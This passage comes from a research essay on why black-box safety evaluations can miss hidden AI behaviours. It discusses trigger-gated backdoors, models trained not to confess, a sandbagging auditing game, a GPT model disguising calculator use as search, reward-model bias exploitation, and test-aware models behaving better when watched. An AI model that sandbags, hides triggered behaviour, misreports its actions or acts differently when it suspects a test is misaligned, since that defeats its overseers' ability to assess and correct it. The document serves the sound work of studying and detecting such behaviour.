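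Nottingham is right about the unknown average. The processed count is a function of Y and θ together. θ is outside knowledge for a reader who doesn't know it, like an answer key, so the general bound for a transcript and outside knowledge applies. Pimentel and Cotterell's mathematics is also correct. They calculate averages with θ fixed at its true value, so subtracting θ counts as an ordinary operation on Y. The two sides disagree about whether the choice of that operation counts as information.

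The objection works less well for RSA. Nottingham says that someone trying out decryptions could not pick the real message from the gibberish without knowing the language. That can be true of a cipher with a secret shared key, but with RSA the reader can encrypt each candidate, including its random characters, with the public key and check whether the result matches the intercepted text. The private key adds no Shannon information either, because it can be computed from the public one, so computation alone is enough to make the message usable.

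The decryption method and BERT's knowledge of English count as part of the processing because both are general knowledge, which is the same whatever the value of D.

Processing adds information about D when the person who chose it already knew something about D. Hadley and Gultepe, for example, calculated how training on lists from steered teachers would shift the original model's activations. In Gemma, the shift clearly lined up with the steering vector for the right animal. But they had vectors for the candidate animals to compare it with, and they write that they would probably not have identified the trait without these. Part of their success therefore came from a shortlist that an auditor would not normally have.

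All of these cases are consistent with Shannon's inequality, which holds for any processing function chosen without knowledge of D. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that, under an assumption about the reader's beliefs, their measure never exceeds Shannon's mutual information. They also prove that the two converge as a reader with suitable beliefs sees more data.

More recent work separates two things that a limited reader can find in data. Finzi and colleagues, who described how computation creates information for such readers, look for the program that describes the data most briefly while running within a time limit T:

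P\* = the program that minimises |P| + average of log₂(1/P(X)).

The program's length, |P\*|, is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure the reader can learn. The remaining term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that reader.

A pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of k bits into a much longer output of n bits. The output's Shannon entropy is still only k bits, because the seed determines the whole output. But Finzi and colleagues prove that if the generator is secure, its output has almost n bits of entropy and almost no learnable structure for any reader limited to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a power of the input's length).

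Number lists from an owl-loving teacher could look almost as random to a reader who doesn't know what to look for. Epiplexity wouldn't settle whether they contain the trait, because it measures all structure, relevant or not. Usable information is a better measure for this. Xu and colleagues show that it can be estimated from examples for which D is known. The error shrinks as the number of examples increases and grows with the complexity of the rules in F. An auditor could build teachers with and without a suspected trait and train classifiers on their lists. A low estimate would rule out detection only by the kinds of classifier in F, and SALVE shows how much a different kind of reader might still find.

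## Behaviour that the test questions do not bring out

The number lists carried a trait that most readers could not find, but a hidden behaviour can also leave no trace at all if nothing in the test sets it off. Suppose a model misbehaves only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase or kind of user. If no test prompt contains the trigger, the model's transcripts may look exactly like those of a model without the behaviour, and then no grader can tell the two models apart.

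*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) works out how much such triggers limit testing. Let ε be the share of test prompts that contain the trigger, and δ the share of prompts in real use that do. Tests can understate the risk when δ is much larger than ε. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car whose test data include little snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region. The gap is larger still for a model that misbehaves only when it sees no sign of a test, because its ε is close to zero and its δ is close to one.

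Here D is whether the model has the hidden behaviour, and T is the test prompts and everything the model writes in response, including any reasoning or tool calls.

### How many prompts it takes

Srivastava assumes that the safe and unsafe models respond identically to every prompt without the trigger, and that their responses to the trigger are unmistakably different. If the evaluator draws m test prompts at random, and each has probability ε of containing the trigger, the probability that none of them contains it is (1 − ε)ᵐ.

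If each test prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a trigger, the chance that none of 1,000 prompts contains it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 90.5%. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the evaluator needs about ln(20)/ε prompts, where ε is the chance that a prompt contains the trigger. Here that is almost 30,000 prompts. A 99% chance takes about 46,000.

The probability of at least one hit is also the total variation distance between the two models' transcripts, so it fixes the accuracy of the best possible grader. At even prior odds, the figures are:

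| Test prompts | Chance that all miss the trigger | Information about D | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 0.005 bits | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 0.049 bits | 54.8% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 0.43 bits | 81.6% |
| 30,000 | 5.0% | 0.86 bits | 97.5% |

A clean record on 1,000 prompts should therefore reassure the evaluator very little, because it lowers the probability of the hidden behaviour only from 50% to 47.5%. A clean record on 30,000 prompts lowers it from 50% to 4.7%.

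### How wrong an estimate of risk must be

Srivastava's first theorem is about estimating how much harm a model will do in deployment. Score the harm in each response from 0 to 1, and let L be the difference between the average score with the trigger and the average without it. The evaluator has to estimate the model's average score in deployment, which Srivastava calls its risk. The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one:

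1. On a single random test prompt, the two models' transcripts can differ only if the prompt contains the trigger, so the total variation distance between them is at most ε.
2. On m independent prompts, the transcripts can differ only if at least one prompt contains the trigger. So 1 − TV is at least (1 − ε)ᵐ.
3. In deployment, the trigger appears in at least a share δ of prompts, so the two models' risks differ by at least δL. An estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between them is off by at least δL/2.
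4. If the two models are equally likely, any method picks the wrong side with probability at least (1 − TV)/2.

Multiplying the last two quantities gives

average error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

This is an average over the two models, so any method the evaluator uses must have an error at least this large for one of them.

The bound can be doubled to (δL/2)(1 − ε)ᵐ. Any estimate's distances from the two risks add up to at least δL, so when both models would have produced the same transcript, the estimate's error averages at least δL/2 across the two models.

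Suppose the trigger appears in 10% of deployment prompts and always causes the maximum harm, while the model is otherwise harmless. The risk is either 0 or 0.1. An evaluator who ran no tests and always answered 0.05 would be off by 0.05. After 1,000 test prompts with ε at 1 in 10,000, the doubled bound is 0.045, so the tests can remove at most about a tenth of that error.

### When the evaluator adapts its questions

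Random sampling is a poor way to look for something hidden, and a good evaluator would choose each question in the light of earlier answers. Srivastava's second theorem allows this. To defeat clever searching, it scatters the triggers at random among all possible prompts, so that every new prompt has the same probability ε of being a trigger whatever the evaluator has seen so far. The chance of finding one in m questions is then at most mε, or 10% in the example, and

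average error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε).

This result is much weaker because ε replaces δ. Triggers scattered at random are, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing. In the example with L = 1, the bound is about 0.00002, and even the unsafe models have an average risk of only 0.0001. The theorem doesn't show that an adaptive evaluator must miss a danger that is common in deployment. To show that, Srivastava relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. Under these assumptions, a model can have a trigger that is in every deployment prompt but that no efficient tester can find without a secret key.

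All three results concern models built to be as hard to test as possible. Srivastava acknowledges that the results don't imply models trained in the usual way have such triggers.

### What the worst case leaves out

These bounds do not apply to an evaluator who can guess the trigger. If an evaluator lists 200 plausible triggers, with a 60% chance that the real one is among them, trying each one once finds the behaviour 60% of the time, whereas 200 random prompts would find it 2% of the time. Such a list would be useless if triggers were scattered at random, but real triggers often have a meaning that people can think of, just as someone who has driven in winter would think of testing a car in snow.

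Automated searches can find many triggers in ordinary models. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) looked for single prompts that make six recent open models behave in unexpected ways. One of their methods used access to the model's internals to gradually change prompts until they brought out a chosen behaviour. The other generated and tested a great many prompts. They found more than 1,300 patterns of such behaviour. For instance, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian. Some of the behaviours appear in only 1% of responses to the prompt, and others appear almost every time.

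A search for behaviour that the test questions miss depends on a grader to recognise success, and it tends to turn up cases that the grader misjudges too. In the work of Chowdhury and colleagues, an early version of the grader counted advice to apply ice to the skin as encouragement of self-harm. They had people review the results and revised the grader's instructions until its judgements matched the reviewers'. Even after such corrections, the results can't show how much behaviour the search missed.

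Srivastava's bounds also treat a prompt as either containing the trigger or not. In practice, a prompt may have a small chance of producing the behaviour, and an evaluator can measure this chance before the behaviour appears. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the prompt's elicitation probability. They estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to particular harmful outputs, or by sampling many responses to the same prompt.

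A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it draws a harmful response from the model. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −ln Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n, so an evaluator can use the trend among the most dangerous test prompts to predict how dangerous the worst prompts in a larger set would be. Suppose −ln Q is 16 for the top prompt in 100 and 8 for the top prompt in 1,000. The probabilities are then about one in nine million and one in 3,000, so the evaluator would probably see no harmful response. If −ln Q keeps halving with every tenfold increase in n, it will be 4 for the top prompt in 10,000 and 2 for the top prompt in 100,000, which are probabilities of 1.8% and 13.5%.

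Tests on Claude models from 2024 used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the evaluator has the model's probabilities as well as one response to each prompt, so T is larger. But the method can't predict a behaviour with a strict trigger, because there is no trend to extrapolate if every prompt without the trigger has the same elicitation probability as in a safe model.

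Another way to get around the bounds is to bring ε closer to δ by testing on the kind of prompt that people really send. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations with an older model, deletes the last response and has the new model write another. Across several releases of GPT-5 models, the typical estimate of how often a bad behaviour would occur was off by a factor of 1.5. The simulated conversations also looked real to GPT-5.2, which classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of genuine conversations and nearly all of the traditional tests.

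*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports that simulating deployment would have revealed GPT-5.1's "calculator hacking" before release. The model was using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. For GPT-5.4, however, the predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from the choice of conversations.

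OpenAI says that the method can't measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and that a run of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. The probability of missing it is again 90.5%, because a million is a tenth of ten million, just as 1,000 is a tenth of 10,000. Old conversations also can't include a trigger that people will only start to use with the new model.

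### Choosing the next question

Somebody who talks to a model can learn far more than somebody who reads an archive of its answers, because each follow-up question lengthens the transcript and can raise the bound. The chain rule shows where the extra information comes from. Let T₁ be the transcript so far, Q the evaluator's next question and A the model's answer. Then

I(D; T₁,Q,A) = I(D;T₁) + I(D;Q|T₁) + I(D;A|T₁,Q).

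If the evaluator chooses the question using only the transcript so far and perhaps a coin toss, then the middle term is zero and all the new information comes from the model's answer.

The last term can be large even if the first is zero. Suppose half of all models secretly flatter members of one profession, equally likely to be any of 100, and the other half flatter nobody. When an evaluator asks for an example of a message from a user, a model that flatters a profession always mentions that profession, and any other model mentions one of the 100 at random. The first answer carries no information about whether the model is a flatterer, because both kinds of model are equally likely to mention any given profession. But if the evaluator then writes to the model as a member of the profession it mentioned, the response shows whether the model is a flatterer.

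An evaluator who had to fix both questions in advance would have to guess the profession and would be right one time in 100, so the evaluator's best accuracy would be 50.5% instead of 100%. A grader with an archive is in the same position, because it may notice the clue in the first answer but can't ask a second question based on it.

### Investigating 56 models with hidden behaviours

A very similar clue helped investigators in *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). The benchmark has 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, one invents citations about AI safety, and one, called Contextual Optimism, gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treats everybody else normally.

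Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to admit it. Some models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 invented documents that described it.

The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, set its instructions and continue a conversation over several turns. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if a grader judged any of them right. The experimenters compared 13 configurations of tools, with 16 runs for each model in each configuration.

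The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. (The first release of the results gave about 37%, but some models often wrote the user's next message. The experimenters traced this to faulty training data, retrained those models and repeated the experiments.) Behaviours that appear in most conversations, such as flattery, were easy to find. Those that depend on context were much harder to find because the agent often never saw them.

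Three of the tools make a model produce text it might not produce in an ordinary chat. One has it continue a piece of raw text, one has it write the user's message, and one supplies the first words of its response. These tools did not help when the agent had to write all the prompts itself. They were the most effective tools when a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and the agent received all the results.

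| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Agent writes the prompts | Helper writes the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing raw text | 34.5–35.0% | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message | 34.5–35.0% | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the response | 34.5–35.0% | 51.6% |

The tool that helped agents find Contextual Optimism had the model write the user's messages. Agents with chat alone rarely found this behaviour, and none of the tools that used the model's activations helped. But when the model had to invent users, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. Agents then wrote to the model as employees of various AI companies and compared the responses. They identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The evaluators in Srivastava's second theorem never get such a clue, because the model's other answers reveal nothing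 about the trigger.

The success rates also depend on the agent not knowing which 14 behaviours were possible. An auditor with that list could guess ten at random and be right 71% of the time, which is better than any tool achieved. An auditor allowed only one guess would do worse than one allowed ten, so the figures don't show how often an agent could have confidently identified what was wrong with a model.

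White-box tools, which use a model's activations, had mixed results. They helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they made the agent slightly worse on average. In one case, agents with chat alone discovered a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A tool that breaks activations into recognisable features raised this to 8, and one that describes activations in words raised it to 14. Supplying the first words of the response, with a helper's prompts, raised it to 15 without using activations.

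A tool may score poorly because it was badly built. Adding a steering vector for honesty lowered the agent's overall success rate to 22.3%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a redesigned honesty vector found 83–91% of the hidden behaviours in the models trained on documents, compared with 35–39% for the original. That test did not include the models trained on conversations.

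Those models are generally harder to audit. With the stronger training against confession, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of model a real case would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that behaviours added by narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge gradually over a model's whole training.

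Training a model further can also bring out a behaviour without its trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) distinguished seven AuditBench-style models from an unaltered one by how readily each model learned related behaviours.

### Asking the model directly

The simplest way to look for a hidden behaviour is to ask the model whether it has one. This doesn't require the trigger, since a model may be able to describe a behaviour it isn't currently showing. But the answer is informative only if models with the behaviour answer differently from models without it.

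Many of the AuditBench models confessed at first. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often a model described its own hidden behaviour in response to prompts about something else or attempts to make it confess. Before any training against confession, the models that had learned the behaviour from documents did so about 51% of the time, which is not very surprising because the documents had described it in words. The models that had learned only from demonstrations confessed about 9% of the time, so they must have been able to describe behaviour that nobody had described to them.

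In the first release, before the retraining, the stronger training against confession reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%. It used an algorithm called KTO, which learns from examples of both good and bad responses, with evasive answers marked as good and confessions as bad. The models still had their hidden behaviours afterwards, so a developer who stops a model from confessing may only make the behaviour harder to find.

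A confession rate of 1% can still be useful to an evaluator who asks many questions. If every model had an independent 1% chance of confessing on each question, 50 questions would produce at least one confession 39.5% of the time. But some models may confess fairly often and others never, in which case asking more questions would help less.

An evaluator who doesn't already know how a model behaves also has to tell true confessions from false ones. The experimenters knew each model's behaviour, so they could count only accurate descriptions. Models under the original honesty vector often admitted to faults they did not have. A confession is therefore best treated as a suggestion for what to test next. If a model says that it flatters Anthropic's researchers, the evaluator can write to it as one of them and check whether it does.

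Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to give better answers to questions about their own behaviour. Using hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B with known behaviours, they trained one small addition to the weights that made each version describe its own behaviour. They then attached the same addition to the 56 AuditBench models, which had not been used in this training, and 50 of them gave at least some correct descriptions.

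An agent that could use these descriptions succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. That comparison used the earlier AuditBench results. The best tool reached 58.0% after the retraining, so the remaining advantage may be small. Shenoy and colleagues also tried the method on a model that had learned to exploit 52 biases in the system that scored its responses. The model admitted to 16 of them, compared with 2 without the method, but never said that it aimed to get high scores, so an auditor would have had to infer this from the list.

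### Evidence that the agent does not use

A tool can produce good evidence of a hidden behaviour without helping the agent find it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They discovered it by testing each tool's output outside an investigation. In one of these tests, a grader that knew the true behaviour judged whether the output gave strong evidence of it. Some tools did well on such tests but were little or no help to the agent.

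In terms of the data processing inequality, the information is lost between the transcript and the verdict. But the grader in that test had an answer key, and a clue is much easier to recognise when you already know what it points to. Part of the gap may therefore exist because checking an explanation is easier than thinking of it.

The agents' records show three ways they lost evidence or failed to gather it. The first is that they made little use of some tools. In two-thirds of the runs where they could have the model continue raw text, they never did. When they could supply the first words of a response, they often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. The helper model largely solved this problem by generating many varied prompts, which explains why the same three tools worked so much better with it.

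Misleading results also distracted the agents. One configuration gave them 50 conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program that had already tested the model on a standard set of scenarios. Most of these scenarios involved opportunities for sabotage, but few of the hidden behaviours were related to sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents that could only chat with it, and half of them asked about ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself.

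The archive of Petri's conversations helped agents identify some behaviours but made others harder to identify. Agents with the archive identified a model's excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone. For a model that withheld information to protect animals, agents with the archive succeeded in 37 runs, compared with 60 for agents with chat alone. Overall, the success rate was 30.9% with the archive and 35.5% with chat alone.

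The third difficulty was turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the known test cases. A white-box tool found features in its activations related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for this kind of cheating. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents took it for flattery and gave the wrong answer.

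## Models trained to score below their ability

A model can hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Its wrong answers may look just like a weaker model's genuine mistakes, and an evaluator who accepts them as genuine could release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well people can catch models trained to score below their ability. A red team built five models, and a blue team had to work out, without knowing how they were made, which ones were sandbagging and on which tests.

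### The rules

Each sandbagger had a password to prove that it could do better. Adding the password to the prompt had to raise the model's score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test. The other models were benign, meaning they scored at most 5 points below the public models they came from. The red team could also give any model harmless odd habits to confuse the blue team.

The five tests were reasoning puzzles, programming, hacking challenges, graduate-level science questions, and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. The transcripts included the models' written reasoning and any tool calls.

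To win, the blue team had to give every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every benign model at most 50%, with clear evidence for each accusation. It could compare the five models with Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model it knew to be benign, but not with one another. It also could not try to identify the public models they came from.

In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In phase two, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on up to 16 examples of correct work. The team learned how it had done only after both phases were over.

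| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking only, with a habit of using double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with the same habit as Oak | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B padded to look much larger | 95% | 95% |

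The percentages are the blue team's probabilities that each model was sandbagging. In phase one, the team was right only about Oak. It flagged all three benign models and missed Cedar, which it called "the only model that should be deployed". In phase two, it caught Cedar and cleared Maple but changed its mind about Oak, so it was right about two of the five models, one fewer than if it had called them all benign.

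The blue team probably exaggerated its probabilities, because the rules required at least 90% for a successful accusation. It had done better in a trial game with simpler models, where it gave one sandbagger a 91% probability of sandbagging, the other 49%, and no benign model more than 30%. The sandbagger it caught had made mistakes that looked deliberate, such as dropping the last row of a table for no reason. For the main game, the red team trained its sandbaggers to look like a weaker model, and such mistakes became much harder to find.

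### What the blue team saw

The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts. Oak's transcripts showed it repeatedly failing to use its tools properly, which was a real sign of sandbagging, but Llama 3.1 8B sometimes failed in similar ways.

Meanwhile, the benign models seemed to be underperforming on purpose. An AI agent that read Baobab's answers to science questions found the model's 49.9% accuracy suspicious because it was so close to 50%. Yew kept repeating commands that had already failed, as Llama 3.1 8B would, but the team expected better from a model that seemed to have 73 billion parameters. The information about Yew's size came from outside the transcripts and was accurate, but it made the verdict worse.

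The team relied most on changing the prompt. It tried 16 system prompts, including a prayer and a psalm, reasoning that a benign model should not get better at programming after reading a psalm. But benign models often improved with irrelevant prompts, and Yew and Llama 3.1 8B gained more from prompting than Cedar did. An analysis after the game found no significant difference between average gains on tests where a model was sandbagging and tests where it was not.

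Maple's score at tic-tac-toe rose from 5% to 48% when its prompt included a successful game. The blue team took this as strong evidence of sandbagging, but the opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way, so Maple could win by copying the game it had seen.

Prompting did become informative when the researchers compared each sandbagger with the model it came from, because the sandbaggers generally gained more from it. A real auditor would rarely have a trusted model of similar ability for this comparison.

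The best evidence in phase one came from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The blue team trained them to distinguish a model told to be honest from one told to be dishonest. The probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests, and lower scores when it had its password. But double negatives also raised their scores, and they didn't work at all on Oak. The team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later evidence that probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly across kinds of deception.

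Probes of a model's activations can succeed where reading its transcripts fails, because two models may write the same text while computing different things. A grader with access to activations has more evidence than the transcripts, so their limit doesn't apply to it. In a 2025 update on its sandbagging research, UK AISI said such methods may be especially useful for telling apart models that behave identically.

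### When transcripts carry zero bits

Let D indicate whether a low-scoring model is hiding an ability or lacks it, and suppose that both kinds of model are equally likely to give any particular response to any question. Total variation and I(D;T) are then both zero, so no grader can do better than guess. More questions of the same kind would not help, whereas with a rare trigger each extra prompt has a small chance of exposing the behaviour.

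An answer key doesn't help either, because a perfect imitator of the weak model gets each question right with the same probability as the weak model does. In the share-price example, the key was useful because the strong model was right more often than the weak one.

Matching a weaker model's overall score is much easier than matching all its responses. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found 41 pairs of models whose abilities a 40-question test could not distinguish, yet these pairs typically disagreed on about a thousand individual questions. The paper also checked for models whose pattern of right and wrong answers didn't fit their apparent ability. This check flagged at least 90% of runs in which a prompt told the model to fail selectively, but only 35% of runs in which the model did worse throughout the test. Adding a comparison with the model's past ability, which requires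 information from outside the transcripts, raised detection to 94–97%.

A model that underperforms clumsily can reveal that it knows the answers by scoring below chance. Random guessing on 100 questions with four options each would produce a score of 10 or less only about once in 7,000 attempts. A model that scores this low has probably recognised the right answers and avoided them, unless the questions were designed to mislead. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) looked for this pattern in small models told to underperform, but they tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. That preference can also be detected statistically, though *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) points out that a sophisticated model could imitate a typical distribution of answers.

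Cedar's scores show how close the red team came to a perfect imitation of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Cedar | Cedar with its password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles | 61% | 75% | 90% |
| Programming | 39% | 44% | 48% |
| Hacking | 21% | 31% | 58% |
| Science questions | 30% | 37% | 45% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 97% | 59% | 96% |

Cedar clearly differed from the weaker model. Their success rates at tic-tac-toe differ by 38 percentage points, so a grader could tell them apart correctly at least 69% of the time after one game. But the blue team had to answer a harder question: whether Cedar was a sandbagger or an honest model of middling ability. Honest models vary a great deal, and Maple and Baobab were both worse at tic-tac-toe than Cedar.

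The experiment therefore shows only that one team, distracted by false clues, failed to find information about sandbagging in Cedar's transcripts in 160 hours. As with Shin's raters, a better reader might have found something in the same text.

Evaluators can also conclude less from past tests if a model can imitate weakness well. UK AISI searched its records of earlier evaluations, covering many models and tasks, and found no evidence of sandbagging. This is some reassurance that those models weren't sandbagging clumsily or saying that they were doing it, but a search for overt signs would miss a model like Cedar.

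### Training on one correct answer

In phase two, the blue team took a question that Claude Opus could reliably answer and the model under test could not. It trained the model repeatedly on Claude's answer to that one question, then ran the whole test again. Cedar then scored higher on every test than it had with its password. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking challenges. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose from 28% to 64%.

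The data processing inequality still holds, because any extra information comes from the new transcripts that the training produces, just as it could come from answers to follow-up questions. Suppose a sandbagger and a weak model wrote identical transcripts before training, and afterwards scored 92% and 71% on reasoning puzzles, as Cedar and Llama 3.1 8B did. One new answer would let a grader tell them apart with at least 60.5% accuracy, and 100 independent answers would raise this to over 99%.

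One demonstration was probably enough because the sandbaggers still had their abilities, as the passwords showed, and the training only had to affect when they used them. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) supports this explanation with evidence from three smaller models. In most of the sandbaggers it studied, the decision to underperform lay along a single direction in the activations. Resetting the activations along this direction at one layer restored the hidden ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. The edit did not change the weights, so the models are very unlikely to have learned the subject from it.

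The edit failed on sandbaggers whose activations changed in more complicated ways across many layers. Another method worked on those, but it required the password. Even the simple edit required activations from the same model when it answered honestly and when it sandbagged. The blue team had no honest version of Cedar for that comparison.

### Does training teach the ability or reveal it?

One could object that a model that improves after training has simply learned something. If so, a higher score would say little about what the model could do before. The researchers gave the same treatment to benign models, including the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B from which the red team had made both sandbaggers, so the gains can be compared:

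| Test | Cedar | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Largest gain by Baobab, Maple or Yew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles | 17 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Programming | 9 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Hacking | 28 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Science questions | 17 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 41 | 0 | 3 | 70 |

The demonstration raised Cedar's hacking score by 28 percentage points, but raised the scores of Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B by no more than 6 points each. If it had mainly taught Cedar new skills, it would probably have helped at least one of the Llama models about as much. After training, Cedar also scored within 4 points of the trained Llama 3.3 70B on every test, and Oak scored within 1 point of it on hacking. This is what one would expect if the training restored the original model's abilities.

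Tic-tac-toe is different because the demonstration contained a way to win every game. Baobab rose from 28% to 98% and Maple from 5% to 59%, though neither had been sandbagging, so a gain on this test mostly shows that a model can copy the demonstration.

The evidence on programming is weak. Cedar gained 9 points and Llama 3.1 8B gained 8, but Yew gained nothing, even though it performs the same calculations as Llama 3.1 8B. Yew and Llama 3.1 8B had different training settings, but a gain of 8 or 9 points can't support conclusions when the method can give such different results for equivalent models. The researchers also kept whichever stage of training gave the best score, which raises all the gains somewhat.

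Cedar also improved on tests it wasn't trained on. Training it on one science answer raised its hacking score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41, and a science answer can't have taught it to play tic-tac-toe. But Llama 3.1 8B improved by 10 points on reasoning puzzles after training on a programming answer, so some transfer occurs in benign models too. Oak's hacking score did not improve after training on other tests, so a demonstration may have to come from the same test on which the model is sandbagging.

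### Removing sandbagging and detecting it

An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't have to decide whether it was sandbagging. The evaluator can train every model on a correct demonstration and then use the new scores. It does no harm if models that weren't sandbagging also improve, because their earlier scores may have understated their ability too. The exception is a test like tic-tac-toe, where copying the demonstration can make a model look more capable than it is.

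Detection is harder because the evaluator has to decide how large a gain is suspicious. Baobab gained 10 points on science questions, and the blue team continued to accuse it. A cut-off of 15 points would have sorted all five models correctly if tic-tac-toe were left out, but that is easy to say in hindsight. Taylor and Bloom, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, think the blue team might have won using the training if it had had more time and earlier evidence had not misled it.

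Taylor and Bloom also acknowledge that their sandbaggers were not fundamentally different from benign models whose full ability evaluators had failed to elicit. Some change to the prompt makes either kind of model do better, so even a perfect measurement of the gain would not show why the model had scored below its ability.

The reason a model underperforms matters for decisions other than scoring a test. A developer has grounds to distrust a model's behaviour elsewhere if it underperformed deliberately, but not if the original prompt was just badly written. Taylor and colleagues therefore want better detection as well as routine training before evaluations. Detection could also help confirm that the training worked.

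*Propensities Please* (2026) proposes a separate test for a model's disposition to sandbag, or deliberately score below its ability. The evaluator gives the model an ordinary data-analysis test but tells it that a high score would show it could falsify research results. The evaluator then trains the model on invented documents that make this claim more believable, and checks whether its score falls. A fall would suggest that the model is willing to sandbag on dangerous-capability tests, and the evaluator wouldn't need to know its true ability on those tests.

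### How far the results carry over

The red team directly trained its models to underperform, so they never had to reason about whether or how to do it. A model that developed its own reasons to sandbag might have to plan this in writing, where a grader could read it. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 2,419 cases in which prompts had led GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.3 70B to sandbag, and found some sign of it in the written reasoning in every one. But both models are old, and newer ones can do more without writing out their reasoning.

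Cedar and Oak may also have had little understanding that they were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues asked models about their behaviour and tried to make them incriminate themselves, but the sandbaggers did so no more often than the benign models. These methods might work better on a model that knows it is sandbagging, but such a model might also resist attempts to bring out its abilities, which Cedar and Oak had no reason to do.

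The study can't provide reliable detection rates because both sandbaggers came from the same model, and the whole study, including the trial game, involved only ten models and one blue team at a time. All the tests had answers that a program could check. For open-ended work such as research, nobody may be able to supply a correct demonstration, and training a reasoning model on another model's answers could disrupt the way it reasons.

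Developers could instead use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts and requires only a way to judge them. But if the model never makes a good attempt, there is nothing to reward. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models trained to resist reinforcement learning in this way could keep an ability hidden while performing normally on related tasks.

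## Suspicions found in a model's activations but not in its text

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and its transcript may not mention the test. Evaluators often measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, by counting how often a model writes that it suspects a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from UK AISI that show this count can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

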